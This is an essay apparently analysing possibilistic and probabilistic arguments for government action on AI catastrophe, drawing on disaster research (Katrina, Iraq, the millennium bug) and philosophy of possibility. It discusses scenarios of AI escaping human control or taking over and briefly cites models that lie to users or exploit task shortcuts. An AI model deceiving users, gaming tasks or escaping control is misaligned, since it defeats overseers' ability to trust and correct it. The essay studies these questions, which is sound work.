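# Possibility and probability in arguments for urgent action on AI catastrophe

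## The two kinds of argument and the question between them

Arguments for urgent government action on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite catastrophes that AI might cause. Researchers, campaigners and some legislators fear that people will use powerful AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure, or that AI systems will escape human control and leave humanity extinct or permanently powerless. They use two kinds of argument for action. A possibilistic argument rests on what could happen and how bad it would be, with no claim about how likely it is. A probabilistic argument weights the harm by its probability, which may be given as a single figure or only a lower bound. The question between them is whether a government may impose costly measures because a catastrophe is possible, or whether advocates must first show that it is probable enough.

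### One prohibition, two defences

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the political strategist Steve Bannon as a supporter alongside Prince Harry and Hinton, an AI pioneer. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures. Its announcement, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives a list of concerns that begins with economic displacement, ends with "even the possibility of human extinction" and includes no numbers.

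Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned the same prohibition into a draft treaty, presented at a conference in 2026. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and would monitor training runs above 10²². Their defence does include a probability: "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." They add that governments already demand strict safeguards against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

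Neither text is a pure example of its kind. Someone could sign the 2025 statement out of concern for jobs or civil liberties alone, and Scher and colleagues think a halt would also help against war and mass unemployment. Individuals also use both kinds of argument. Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a twenty per cent probability of a catastrophic outcome, but in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* he warns instead of "a catastrophe that many knew was possible" and did too little to prevent. The two arguments are still logically separate. One is "this could end in human extinction, so prohibit it now", and the other is "this has a ten per cent chance of ending in human extinction, so prohibit it now". An objection to one may not affect the other.

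### The possibilistic argument, premise by premise

Philosophers took arguments of this shape apart when they studied the precautionary principle, a family of rules by which a threat of serious harm can justify action before science has established the harm. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, start from an analysis by Neil Manson, who found the same structure in every version: a damage condition (how bad the effect is), a knowledge condition (how much anyone must know about the causal connection) and a remedy. In the version that Manson named the "catastrophe principle", the damage is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is mere epistemic possibility, which means only that nothing we know rules the effect out. Applied to the prohibition, the argument has these premises:

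1. Possibility: superintelligence could cause human extinction.
2. Gravity: human extinction is grave enough to warrant concern.
3. Link: an outcome that is both possible and that grave calls for a prohibition now.

If all the premises hold, the conclusion follows. Hardly anyone disputes that an AI catastrophe would be grave. Some critics do dispute that one is possible, though they often dispute its likelihood at the same time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the views of prominent commentators into premises, compares the investor Marc Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI. Andreessen calls the arguments for existential risk untestable and internally contradictory. The charge of contradiction is an attack on possibility, because a contradictory scenario cannot happen. He also considers it highly improbable that AI will destroy humanity, whereas Yudkowsky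 holds that an AI with the wrong goals could plausibly improve itself and kill everyone. These last two claims can both be true, because a highly improbable event may still have a plausible mechanism. Two people who agreed on that much could still disagree about whether to prohibit anything.

An advocate can strengthen the possibility premise by arguing for a serious possibility, meaning an outcome that present knowledge does not rule out and for which someone can describe a mechanism. This standard excludes purely fanciful outcomes, but it does less to support the link between the premise and the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises the position of the philosopher David Resnik, who requires scientific arguments for a threat's plausibility but stresses that a plausible threat need not be even minimally probable. We might therefore accept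 a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible. So describing a mechanism for a threat does not settle how much anyone should give up to prevent it.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two critics of AI forecasting, uses alien invasion to argue that governments must prioritise. An invasion would be grave, and nobody can exclude it, but few people would pay for planetary defences. Anyone who accepts the link premise in its general form therefore has to explain how AI differs. The natural answer is that companies are actually building powerful AI and researchers can describe how it might go wrong. That may well be a good answer, but it is hard to give without judging AI catastrophe to be more likely than invasion, which brings a rough probability into the argument. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Frank Furedi disagreed over much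 the same issue in debates on worst-case thinking, which means planning from the most damaging outcome one considers possible instead of from the expected one.

The probabilistic defence also needs a link premise. Calling a ten per cent chance of extinction "unacceptable" is a policy judgement that goes beyond the forecast. With a number, one can argue for that judgement by comparing ten per cent with the risks that regulators tolerate elsewhere, or with the break-even probability, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost. But the number does not determine which measure to adopt. Scher and colleagues list several alternatives to their treaty, including licensing AI development, giving defenders early access to new capabilities, and a joint international project. They reject these because they believe that nobody, including regulators, knows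 how to give advanced AI systems human values. A possibilistic advocate of the treaty would need the same claim about remedies.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The word "risk" makes the two kinds of argument easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses of the word. In one, a risk is an unwanted event that may or may not occur. In another, it is the probability of that event, and in a third, now standard in many disciplines, it is the probability multiplied by the severity. "AI poses a risk of extinction" is a possibilistic claim in the first of these senses and a probabilistic claim in the other two.

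Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) shows how close the two kinds of argument can be. He defines a risk as a nonzero probability that something will go wrong. On that definition, AI still poses an existential risk even if an objection considerably lowers the probability of catastrophe, so long as the probability stays above zero. He denies that he is making an argument like Pascal's Wager, in which a minute chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else, and puts his own probability of catastrophe in the next hundred years at about ten per cent. That estimate makes his case probabilistic, because his definition, though worded in terms of probability, requires only that catastrophe be possible.

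The classic distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, either by calculation (as with dice) or from statistics of past cases (as with fire insurance). He used "uncertainty" for what they cannot measure, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count. Knight observed that a person facing a single case still expresses an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and "feels" toward it as toward any other probability. He thought that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to the person's conduct in that one case. Writers on AI therefore go further than Knight did when they treat his distinction as proof that a probability for a unique event is meaningless, as they sometimes do.

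Decision theorists later added a third category, ignorance, but disagreed about what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term for decisions where no probabilistic information exists. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uncertainty already covers that case if the possible outcomes are known, and ignorance begins where we cannot list them. The European Environment Agency has rightly complained that definitions in this area are confusing. The Internet Encyclopedia's definition is more useful for AI, because part of the worry concerns failures that nobody has yet thought of. The categories are also hard to separate in practice. As the Stanford entry points out, hardly any decision outside textbook examples with fair dice involves probabilities known for certain, so treating a choice as one "under risk" almost always simplifies it.

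In place of a measured frequency, people offer a subjective probability, a number that expresses a person's degree of belief. In discussions of AI, p(doom) is the informal name for someone's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a wide public received such numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, had put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over ten per cent. Axios explains that people inside a laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside took it for a measured failure rate, and Axios compares what they heard to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

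"Catastrophe" also covers a wide range. Scher and colleagues distinguish a permanent loss of human control from wars, cyberattacks and engineered pandemics that AI helped to bring about, which would be terrible but which they think humanity would probably survive. Existential risk is the risk of the worst outcomes. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that analysts who use the term care about more than extinction, since other outcomes could be similarly bad. The usual example is a humanity that survives with no say over its future. An advocate who proves that AI could cause a catastrophe in the wider sense has not yet proved that it could cause an existential one, and justifying a measure as burdensome as a global prohibition may require the stronger claim.

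An unweighted scenario is a future that its author describes as plausible without giving it a probability. Axios describes one in which AI begins to improve AI faster than humans can follow, until the resulting systems are too capable for their makers to control. Such a description can support the possibility premise by supplying a mechanism, and it can vividly convey how grave the outcome would be. But it doesn't establish how much weight the scenario deserves relative to other possible futures, however vivid it is.

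### Why AI sharpens the dispute

For many dangers, the two kinds of argument hardly compete, because someone can estimate the probability. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Even for an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and the physics of collisions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts both examples with AI, which lacks a reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to base an estimate on. Forecasters try substitutes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but the essay argues that neither bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. It concludes that subjective estimates of this risk are guesses. How good the experts' guesses are is partly an empirical question,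 but they are not based on a count of past cases.

Waiting for evidence may not resolve this difficulty, because the evidence may arrive together with the harm, as the same essay concedes. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that even indirect ways of gathering empirical evidence typically require someone to build powerful AI, which raises the risk of extinction if that risk exists. Defenders of precaution have long pointed to asbestos, where proof of the link with lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage. Survivors could learn from asbestos and regulate the next substance sooner, but nobody would be left to do so after extinction.

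Still, a case made without proof needs good arguments. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticises a leading argument for existential risk from AI, holds that the unprecedented policy interest in the subject needs a correspondingly strong argument. An advocate could try to provide one without estimating a probability. Some evidence is also available without a catastrophe having occurred. Scher and colleagues cite models that lie to their users or exploit unintended shortcuts in the tasks they are given. Such cases make a mechanism more credible but don't show how often disasters would happen.

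### Study, prepare or restrict

"Act now" can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them. A government can study the danger by funding research and testing, prepare by building the means to limit or repair the damage, or restrict the technology by setting conditions on its development or banning it. Manson's remedies range similarly from research on alternatives through regulation to ending the activity. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstinence (not doing the risky thing), prevention (making harm less likely), mitigation (reducing harm while the activity continues) and amelioration (repairing harm later). Restriction covers abstinence and much of prevention, while preparation covers mitigation and amelioration.

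The link premise has to be far stronger for some of these than for others. It is easy to accept that possible extinction justifies a research budget, since little is lost if the fear proves unfounded. But Scher and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a prohibition would deprive people of benefits of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and add some danger of authoritarian abuse. One can therefore consistently accept that extinction is possible, support research and preparation for that reason, and reject the treaty. However, research may add to the danger if it consists of building more powerful systems to observe them.

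*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should refuse to restrict AI development on the basis of these forecasts and should instead adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader's comment beneath the essay raises a fair difficulty. If nobody can estimate the risk, how can the essay claim that restrictions are likely to increase it? And shouldn't the chosen policies also do well if the risk is high? Modest measures that do some good when the risk is negligible may be inadequate when it is high.

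The campaign group PauseAI moves in the opposite direction, starting with probabilities. Its web page ranks the p(doom) figures of well-known people alongside other risks, from one round of Russian roulette down to a year's risk of shark attack. It then tells readers that "However high your p(doom) is, you probably agree" that AI companies should not gamble with our future. This appeal includes readers who share the view of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher near the bottom of the list, who considers the danger less likely than an asteroid catastrophe. Such readers might be willing to pay for research, but the figures give them no reason to support a pause. The appeal must therefore rest on something else, perhaps on possibility or on the lack of public consent.

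### Importance and urgency

The discussion so far concerns whether a danger deserves action, not when, so the word "now" in the link premise needs separate support. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a well-known statement of the core argument for concern about misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its designers did not intend. Its main arguments do not require the dangerous systems to appear within any particular period, and it does not address which interventions are currently available. A reader who is fully persuaded by it will conclude that the problem is important, but will still need further argument to decide whether to legislate this year or in ten years.

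A premise about timing can take several forms. The catastrophe may come soon. It may be distant, but the remedy may take so long to set up that work must start early, as with a treaty that requires inspections. Or the remedy may be available now but not later. Scher and colleagues rely mostly on the last of these. They argue that AI could begin to speed up AI research, specialised chips could spread, and the concentrated supply chain that makes monitoring practical could loosen, and they consider all three more likely the longer an agreement is delayed. They also say that superintelligence *may* arrive soon. Their case therefore gives a numerical probability for the harm, but only a comparative judgement about delay and a claim that an early date is possible. An opponent could accept the ten per cent and still ask how much of that probability falls in the next few years, which a calculation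 of urgency would need to establish first.

The 2025 statement contains even less argument. Its single sentence specifies when the prohibition may end but gives no reason why it must begin at once.

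## Worst-case thinking in disaster research and its critics

Clarke and Furedi argued about hurricanes, terrorism and old computer code. We know how those cases turned out, so we can check some of their claims against events, which nobody can yet do for claims about an AI catastrophe.

### Clarke's case for possibility

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University who studies disasters, argues in *Worst Cases* (Clarke, 2005) that disasters are a normal part of life and that people who concentrate on probabilities tend to forget what is possible. Just after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Howard interviewed him for *Disaster Could Have Been Far Worse, Says Sociologist* (Howard, 2005). He told her that people who think probabilistically ask how likely an event is and stop worrying if the chance is very low, while people who think possibilistically ask what the consequences will be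 if the unlikely event happens.

Part of Clarke's case is statistical. His later article *Possibilistic thinking* (2008) objects that large disasters do not provide a meaningful distribution of events that approximates a normal curve. Anyone who measures the heights of a thousand adults can say what is average and how rare a two-metre adult is. Disasters are too few and too unlike one another for that. In an extract from the book, reproduced in idiolect's *Probability/Possibility* (2005), Clarke says that among real disasters there are no "average events". This is a good objection to using the normal curve but a weaker one to using probability in general, because engineers can estimate how often a great flood will recur without assuming that floods cluster around an average. However, their estimates for the rarest floods rest on very few observations, and for an event without precedent there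 are none.

Clarke also thinks that probabilities mislead people who have them. "If we imagine the future in terms of probabilities, then risks look safe", he writes in the same extract, because almost any particular big event is unlikely. The blog's author adds that the risk looks different if we consider rare events as a class. If a country faces a hundred independent dangers, each with a one per cent chance of striking in a given year, the chance that at least one strikes that year is about 63 per cent. This supports Clarke's warning, but it is itself a probability calculation, and it counts only against the habit of looking at one danger over one short period. Clarke suspects that the habit suits those in power, since governments nearly always have an interest in offering reassuring odds.

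Clarke's everyday examples are less convincing. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, on his publisher's website, he says air passengers know that a crash is extremely unlikely, and also know what happens if an aircraft gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it reasonable to worry about both. He also says that hardly anyone expects to die today, yet we call people without life insurance irresponsible. Both examples show that severity matters, but probability matters in them too. Passengers board because crashes are rare, and insurers use death rates to set premiums. Someone who weights harm by its probability can also have good reason to buy life insurance, since losing a parent's income would hurt a family far more than paying the premium. Clarke is arguing against someone who ignores any event below a certain probability, however bad it would be, which is cruder than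 ordinary risk analysis.

Clarke's article offers possibilistic thinking as a complement to probabilistic thinking, one that highlights consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood of occurrence". He told Howard that he wanted a balance and would not throw out probabilism. A purely possibilistic argument therefore goes further than he does. He also acknowledged that acting on possibilistic thinking "is going to cost us". It would have meant evacuating New Orleans on the Thursday before Katrina, he said, but the storm might then have turned towards Tampa.

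### Telling a good "what if" from a bad one

If anything possible may count, a planner needs some way to judge which imagined possibilities deserve attention. The 2008 article proposes several conceptual tools for this, and a chapter of *Worst Cases* explains how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one. The book recommends the wise use of counterfactuals, which are imagined alternatives to what actually happened.

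Before Hurricane Katrina, Schleifstein and McQuaid (2002) described a worst case for New Orleans that was based on a real storm. In *The Big One*, they reported that Hurricane Georges, a Category 2 storm, did not hit the city directly in 1998, yet its waves came less than a foot short of spilling over the levees. They wrote that a more powerful hurricane could have caused the worst case that emergency officials feared if it had taken a slightly different course. Georges itself had been on such a course sixteen hours before landfall, so readers only have to imagine a stronger storm that stayed on it.

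Risk analysts have since turned the method into a procedure. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* describes a search in which analysts start from the historical catalogue and repeatedly consider how each event could have turned out a little worse, until they find disasters that the record does not contain. Woo (2021) applies the idea to a failed terrorist plot against aviation. He suggests that if analysts had imagined it succeeding, the industry might have changed its hijacking protocol six years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, to stop intruders from taking control of a cockpit. Woo takes the imagined version seriously because the plot had a "non-trivial probability" of success, so a rough judgement of likelihood helps to decide which counterfactuals deserve attention. The method also needs a near miss to start from, so it is much less useful when the record contains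 no smaller events like the feared one.

Without such limits the idea becomes very loose. The magazine Christianity Today, reviewing the book, complained that Clarke's "worst cases" range from the Hindenburg airship fire to human extinction, and that a notion this broad is of little use. Even the figures for a single scenario vary. Clarke told Howard that one railway car of chlorine near Los Angeles puts four million people at risk, while the publisher's description of the book imagines a scenario in which such a car kills seven million. Clarke himself says that worst cases can always be worse, so a planner told to prepare for the worst case still has to decide where to stop.

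### What Katrina shows

Clarke's book, which he finished before Katrina struck in August 2005, included a scenario in which New Orleans floods. He later called the disaster "predictable and predicted", an easy case among worst cases, and blamed officials for incompetence and a failure of imagination.

The record supports the first of these charges better than the second. Ivor van Heerden, a hurricane expert at Louisiana State University, had been modelling since 2001 how a storm could flood the city and had tried, at times desperately, to make officials listen, according to NOVA's *The Man Who Predicted Katrina*. In 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Army Corps of Engineers and others rehearsed the response to a fictional "Hurricane Pam", whose surge topped the levees and forced more than a million people to evacuate. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* column recalls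 that FEMA's regional director was pleased with the progress that week. So the responsible agencies had considered the worst case a year before the flood, but this did not produce adequate preparation.

People also did not have to rely on possibility alone, because the probability of a severe storm could be estimated. The Independent Levee Investigation Team (2006) traces the city's defences to a plan that Congress authorised in 1965. The plan aimed to protect the city from a storm with an estimated return period of 200 to 300 years, roughly a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane. A return period is the average interval between storms at least that severe, so the chance in any one year was between a third and a half of one per cent. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such storm in the forty years before Katrina was roughly 12 to 18 per cent. These figures are for the storm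 alone, and do not cover how likely the levees were to fail.

Katrina is good evidence for Clarke's main complaint, that people neglect rare disasters. It does not show that officials will act on a possibility when they fail to act on a probability, because they had both a usable estimate and a vivid scenario and acted adequately on neither. The warning in the 2002 newspaper series, "It's just a matter of time", was itself a claim about likelihood.

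### Furedi's reply

Frank Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent, sees Clarke as an advocate of a much broader change in how Western societies manage risk. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, a 2009 law-review article, he argues that these societies have lost confidence in their ability to know the future and now manage risks by speculating about them. He makes three main objections to possibilistic thinking.

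Furedi's criticism closest to Clarke's own text concerns the question "What can possibly go wrong?" It invites the answer "everything", and Furedi thinks people then often treat what can go wrong as likely to go wrong. Clarke could reply that he distinguishes possibility from probability, but Furedi argues that institutions do not. He cites David Runciman's study of Tony Blair, who relied on expert risk assessment while insisting that the risks of terrorism are never fully knowable, and concludes that worst-case thinking usually prevails where it coexists with risk assessment. If he is right, Clarke's balance between the two approaches is reasonable in theory but hard to maintain in government. But Furedi supports the claim mainly with quotations from politicians, officials and campaigners, and does not measure whether people who hear a worst case go on to overestimate its probability.

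Furedi also objects that ignorance becomes a reason to act. Defenders of precaution often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He replies that this treats action without evidence as equivalent to action based on evidence. The slogan is partly right. A failed search is weak evidence of absence if nobody looked hard, but strong evidence if a thorough search would almost certainly have found something. A failed search cannot ordinarily make the danger more likely than it seemed before, so the slogan does not justify treating missing evidence as a sign of a hidden threat.

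Finally, Furedi objects that the demand for action has no natural limit. If the harm is catastrophic and nobody can wait for proof, taking every precaution immediately seems justified. The security writer Bruce Schneier took up Furedi's argument for a wider audience in *Worst-Case Thinking* (Schneier, 2010). He calls worst-case thinking half of a cost-benefit analysis and says it can support any position or its opposite. For example, a nuclear power station might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and society might collapse. He also holds that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. That rule is hard to apply to a new technology, because both the technology and the law restricting it are changes.

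### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

Furedi's best examples come from Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary. At a briefing in February 2002, Rumsfeld spoke of "unknown unknowns", and when a reporter asked for evidence that Iraq supplied terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, he answered that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

Vice-President Dick Cheney had gone further in private, according to the journalist Ron Suskind. Jeremy Waldron retells the episode in the London Review of Books. Two months after the attacks of September 2001, Cheney learned that a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden. While his advisers speculated about how likely the man was to have offered nuclear help, Cheney said that even if the chance was one per cent, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

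This "one percent doctrine" does mention a probability, but only as a threshold. Treating one per cent as certainty means no longer multiplying the harm by its probability, so a planner would spend up to a hundred times too much to prevent it. Waldron's example of where this led shows the kind of limitless demand that Furedi describes. American officials suspected that al-Qaida was hiding the co-ordinates of its targets inside digital images, and on several occasions in 2003 large numbers of soldiers were sent to Grand Central Station in New York. The suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded.

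Iraq itself fits the doctrine less neatly. Waldron supposes that very few people who sincerely thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as one per cent; they might have said one in three or one in five. Treating a one-in-five chance as a certainty inflates the expected harm fivefold, which is a serious error but much smaller than the hundredfold error of treating one per cent as certainty. The graver fault was neglecting the harm the war itself would do. Waldron lists tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi dead, sectarian violence and civil war, and an expensive occupation with no end in sight. A planner who left all this out would have gone badly wrong even with a perfect estimate of the probability of weapons. Waldron also believes that some officials lied about their convictions and wanted the war for other reasons, and to that extent we can learn little from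 the war about any rule for making decisions.

Critics noticed early that the language of the war resembled that of environmental policy. spiked's *Precaution goes to war* (2002) observed that Robin Grove-White, a British advocate of the precautionary principle, had warned of "unknown unknowns" in genetic modification the year before Rumsfeld used the phrase. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) argued that the American security strategy of September 2002 amounted to adopting the precautionary principle against terrorism, because it called for attacks on potential enemies before their threat was imminent and obliged "rogue" states to show that they had no weapons of mass destruction. Furedi repeats two quotations from their work, in which President Bush warned that if America waited for threats to materialise it would have waited too long, and the European Union's environment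 commissioner said that someone who smells smoke does not wait until the house is burning down.

The parallel shows that both sides of politics use this form of argument. It doesn't show that the arguments are equally good, since a war and a restriction on a chemical differ greatly in the harm and expense they may cause and in how easily a government can reverse them. Precaution did not clearly favour the war, because an invasion also has uncertain and potentially catastrophic consequences. Runciman, in the London Review of Books (2004), read Blair's case for it as an appeal to err on the side of caution, though Blair himself said that this was not a time to do so. Stern and Wiener accept that policymakers should consider worst cases, but want them to assess the full portfolio of risks, including those an intervention increases as well as those it reduces. They recommend a formal review for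 counterterrorism measures, like the one for health and environmental rules.

Furedi quotes Clarke as saying that the precautionary principle may be most useful for making policymakers think about unexpected interactions and unintended consequences. Policymakers who applied this advice to the invasion of Iraq would have asked about the worst case for the occupation as well as for leaving Saddam Hussein in power. The advocates of war considered only the latter. This supports Furedi's fear about how institutions use Clarke's method, but does little to discredit the method itself.

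### The millennium bug

Furedi's other case began with a real defect. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might behave as if it were 1900. Experts could describe the mechanism exactly, but they did not know how many systems would fail or how far the failures would spread.

The forecasts Furedi collects were often extreme. The economist Edward Yardeni thought the bug could cause famine in the United States, and a Pentagon consultant said that in the worst case one could not rule out a social collapse like those in Rwanda or Bosnia. The consultancy Gartner predicted that thirty per cent of companies worldwide would suffer a critical software failure. Lloyd's of London refused to insure ships without a certificate of compliance. Furedi says the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the bug, and the predicted collapse did not come. He concludes that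 precautionary delusions can be enormously expensive. He quotes the computing journalist Larry Seltzer, who suspected a good deal of deception in pursuit of consulting fees but also thought that many experienced people with nothing to gain had sincerely believed in the danger.

Furedi's evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. Everyone agrees that there was a great deal of repair and no collapse, but we should expect that both if the threat was exaggerated and if it was serious and the repairs worked. Suppose that an observer in 1999 thought it equally likely that the threat was serious or exaggerated. Suppose also that the repairs had a 90 per cent chance of averting a serious threat, and that an exaggerated one would certainly have come to nothing. The absence of a collapse should then lower the observer's probability of a serious threat only from 50 per cent to about 47, so it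 is very weak evidence that the threat was exaggerated.

Furedi gives no count of the systems that failed, and he does not compare countries that prepared thoroughly with countries that did little. If the countries that did little suffered no more than the rest, that would be strong evidence that much of the money was wasted. The comparison would have to allow for how heavily each country relied on computers, and for repairs that a software maker paid for in one country and shipped to customers in another. Repair logs would also help show whether the money was wasted, if they recorded what each defect would have done uncorrected. An organisation that wants to find out whether a precaution was worth the money has to plan for such comparisons beforehand, for instance by leaving unrepaired a few systems whose failure would do no harm.

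The case is also only partly an example of possibilistic thinking. Some of the warnings, such as those of social collapse, described mere possibilities that nobody could rule out. But people can also exaggerate a danger when they give it a probability, and Furedi treats Gartner's numerical forecast of thirty per cent as part of the same scare.

### What the dispute leaves a planner

Furedi gives good reasons to distrust worst cases, but he writes as though probabilities were readily available to replace them. He says they "can be calculated and managed" and that humanity knows quite a lot about the world. Yet he offers no figure for the chance that Iraq had forbidden weapons, or that unrepaired software would have caused a disaster. Benjamin Friedman, who is on the same side, is more candid. In *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (Regulation, 2008), which criticises precaution in American defence policy,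 he wants governments to judge dangers by cost-benefit analysis but concedes that the necessary information about likelihood and magnitude is unavailable. A reader commenting beneath Schneier's essay warned that an invented distribution can be worse than admitted ignorance, and blamed one for the mispricing of mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

Clarke worries about asteroids, influenza, trains and chemical plants, and warns that nursing homes would make excellent terrorist targets. The *Short Cuts* column asked how many other priorities a society should shelve to prepare for all this. Clarke advises keeping a balance, but this does not answer the question. Someone with a fixed budget has to rank such dangers, and ranking them by severity alone would always put the asteroid first.

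The two men disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different measures in mind. Clarke's advice is largely about preparing for disasters by assuming that large organisations will fail, moving resources to the local level, and treating teachers and undertakers as part of the critical infrastructure. Much of this is useful in many kinds of disaster, so a planner can justify it without knowing which one will come. Furedi's examples are a war and a worldwide repair programme, both enormously expensive and each aimed at one danger. Evacuating a city falls between these, and Clarke himself admitted that a false alarm in that case would cost a good deal.

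New Orleans based the design of its new flood defences after Katrina on likelihood, even though the worst case was still fresh in everyone's memory. According to ENR's *Katrina Disaster Risk Study Ends Monumental Work*, engineers designed the $14.3 billion system of levees, gates and floodwalls for a flood with a one per cent chance of occurring in any given year, the usual standard. There is about a one in four chance that a flood at least that severe will come within thirty years, and the city still needs a plan for when water comes over the top of the defences.

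## Showing that an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility

The engineers who rebuilt New Orleans's flood defences could work from a record of past storms. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so an advocate of urgent action must first show that one could happen at all. "Could" covers claims of very different strength, from the claim that a story of catastrophe is consistent with itself to the claim that a chain of events that could lead to one has already begun.

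### Five grades of possibility

Each grade asks for more than the one before it:

1. No contradiction: the description of the scenario is coherent.
2. Physical possibility: no law of nature forbids it.
3. Consistency with what we know: it also fits the particular facts. An AI takeover in 2019 would have broken no law of physics, but we know that it did not happen.
4. A described mechanism: someone can explain how circumstances like ours would lead to it.
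5. Partial demonstration: some of the steps have already happened.

A serious possibility needs a described mechanism but not a partial demonstration.

Some people doubt that superintelligence is even a coherent idea. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and if these do not add up to a single quantity, "more intelligent than any human" may not mean anything. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider this doubt, which the philosopher David Chalmers has discussed, in *AI Survival Stories*. One reply, from Nick Bostrom, is that we can at least make sense of a mind that has ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster. Cappelen and colleagues add that the danger may not depend on superintelligence. Millions of AI systems of roughly human ability might be enough if they controlled weapons and much of the economy. Human brains are physical objects, so it is hard to see which law of nature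 would rule out machines of that ability. The harder questions are whether a catastrophe is consistent with everything else we know and how it would happen.

### Shown to be possible, or merely not excluded

The philosopher Gregor Betz studied these questions for climate change. *What's the worst case?* (Betz, 2010) argues that nobody can reliably predict the climate with probabilities, so scientists should distinguish between types of possibility. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz, 2016), which takes some of its vocabulary from Clarke's book on worst cases, defines these types. A possibility is "verified" when someone has shown that it is consistent with our background knowledge, and "falsified" when someone has shown that it is inconsistent with that knowledge. Verifying a possibility does not mean showing that the event will happen. Many outcomes are neither verified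 nor falsified, so we merely cannot exclude them.

Someone who dismisses an AI catastrophe because nobody has proved that it could happen reasons as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did about sea-level rise in 2001. The IPCC took its range of future rises entirely from climate models that did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. It left out larger rises, which nobody had shown to be either possible or impossible. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, calls this a "verificationist fallacy" because it treats anything not proved possible as impossible. The IPCC has since given upper bounds as well as projections.

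Refuting every known version of a scenario does not prove it impossible. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might create tiny black holes that would eventually swallow the Earth. A safety group argued that no consistent physical account allowed for this. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he notes that the argument covers only the accounts that someone had thought of. Similarly, if today's AI scenarios were all refuted, there could still be one that nobody has thought of, though this would become less likely each time a thorough search found nothing new.

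Advocates are more likely to make the opposite mistake. Betz warns against concluding that an outcome is possible merely because a model produced it. Climate and economic models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, so their results may conflict with what we know. (By this standard the IPCC had not verified its own range in 2001, which is hard to reconcile with his account of that case.) The warning also applies to written scenarios. A detailed story of an AI takeover may read smoothly but depend on building factories faster than anyone could. Until someone checks the story's assumptions, it doesn't establish that a takeover could happen that way. Most published AI scenarios have probably been neither ruled out nor verified in Betz's sense.

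His standard may be too strict. Katzav (2023) argues in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* that climate scientists do not follow it when they explore new hypotheses. One of his examples is Antarctica, where floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them. If warming removes the shelves, it may expose cliffs so tall that they collapse, and each collapse may expose another cliff. In 2016 DeConto and Pollard used a computer model of this process to support the claim that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. Katzav finds that researchers in this field often call an outcome possible without showing that it is consistent with everything they know. Katzav defines an outcome as possible if we do not know it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the circumstances, laws and mechanisms involved.

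This test is fairer for AI, since nobody could check a claim about the future of society against everything we know. It is still demanding, because it requires at least approximate knowledge of how the system in question works. Glaciologists know a good deal about how ice breaks, but nobody has comparably reliable laws for predicting which goals an AI system will acquire in training. The mechanism for an AI catastrophe therefore rests on less reliable knowledge than the one for the ice cliffs.

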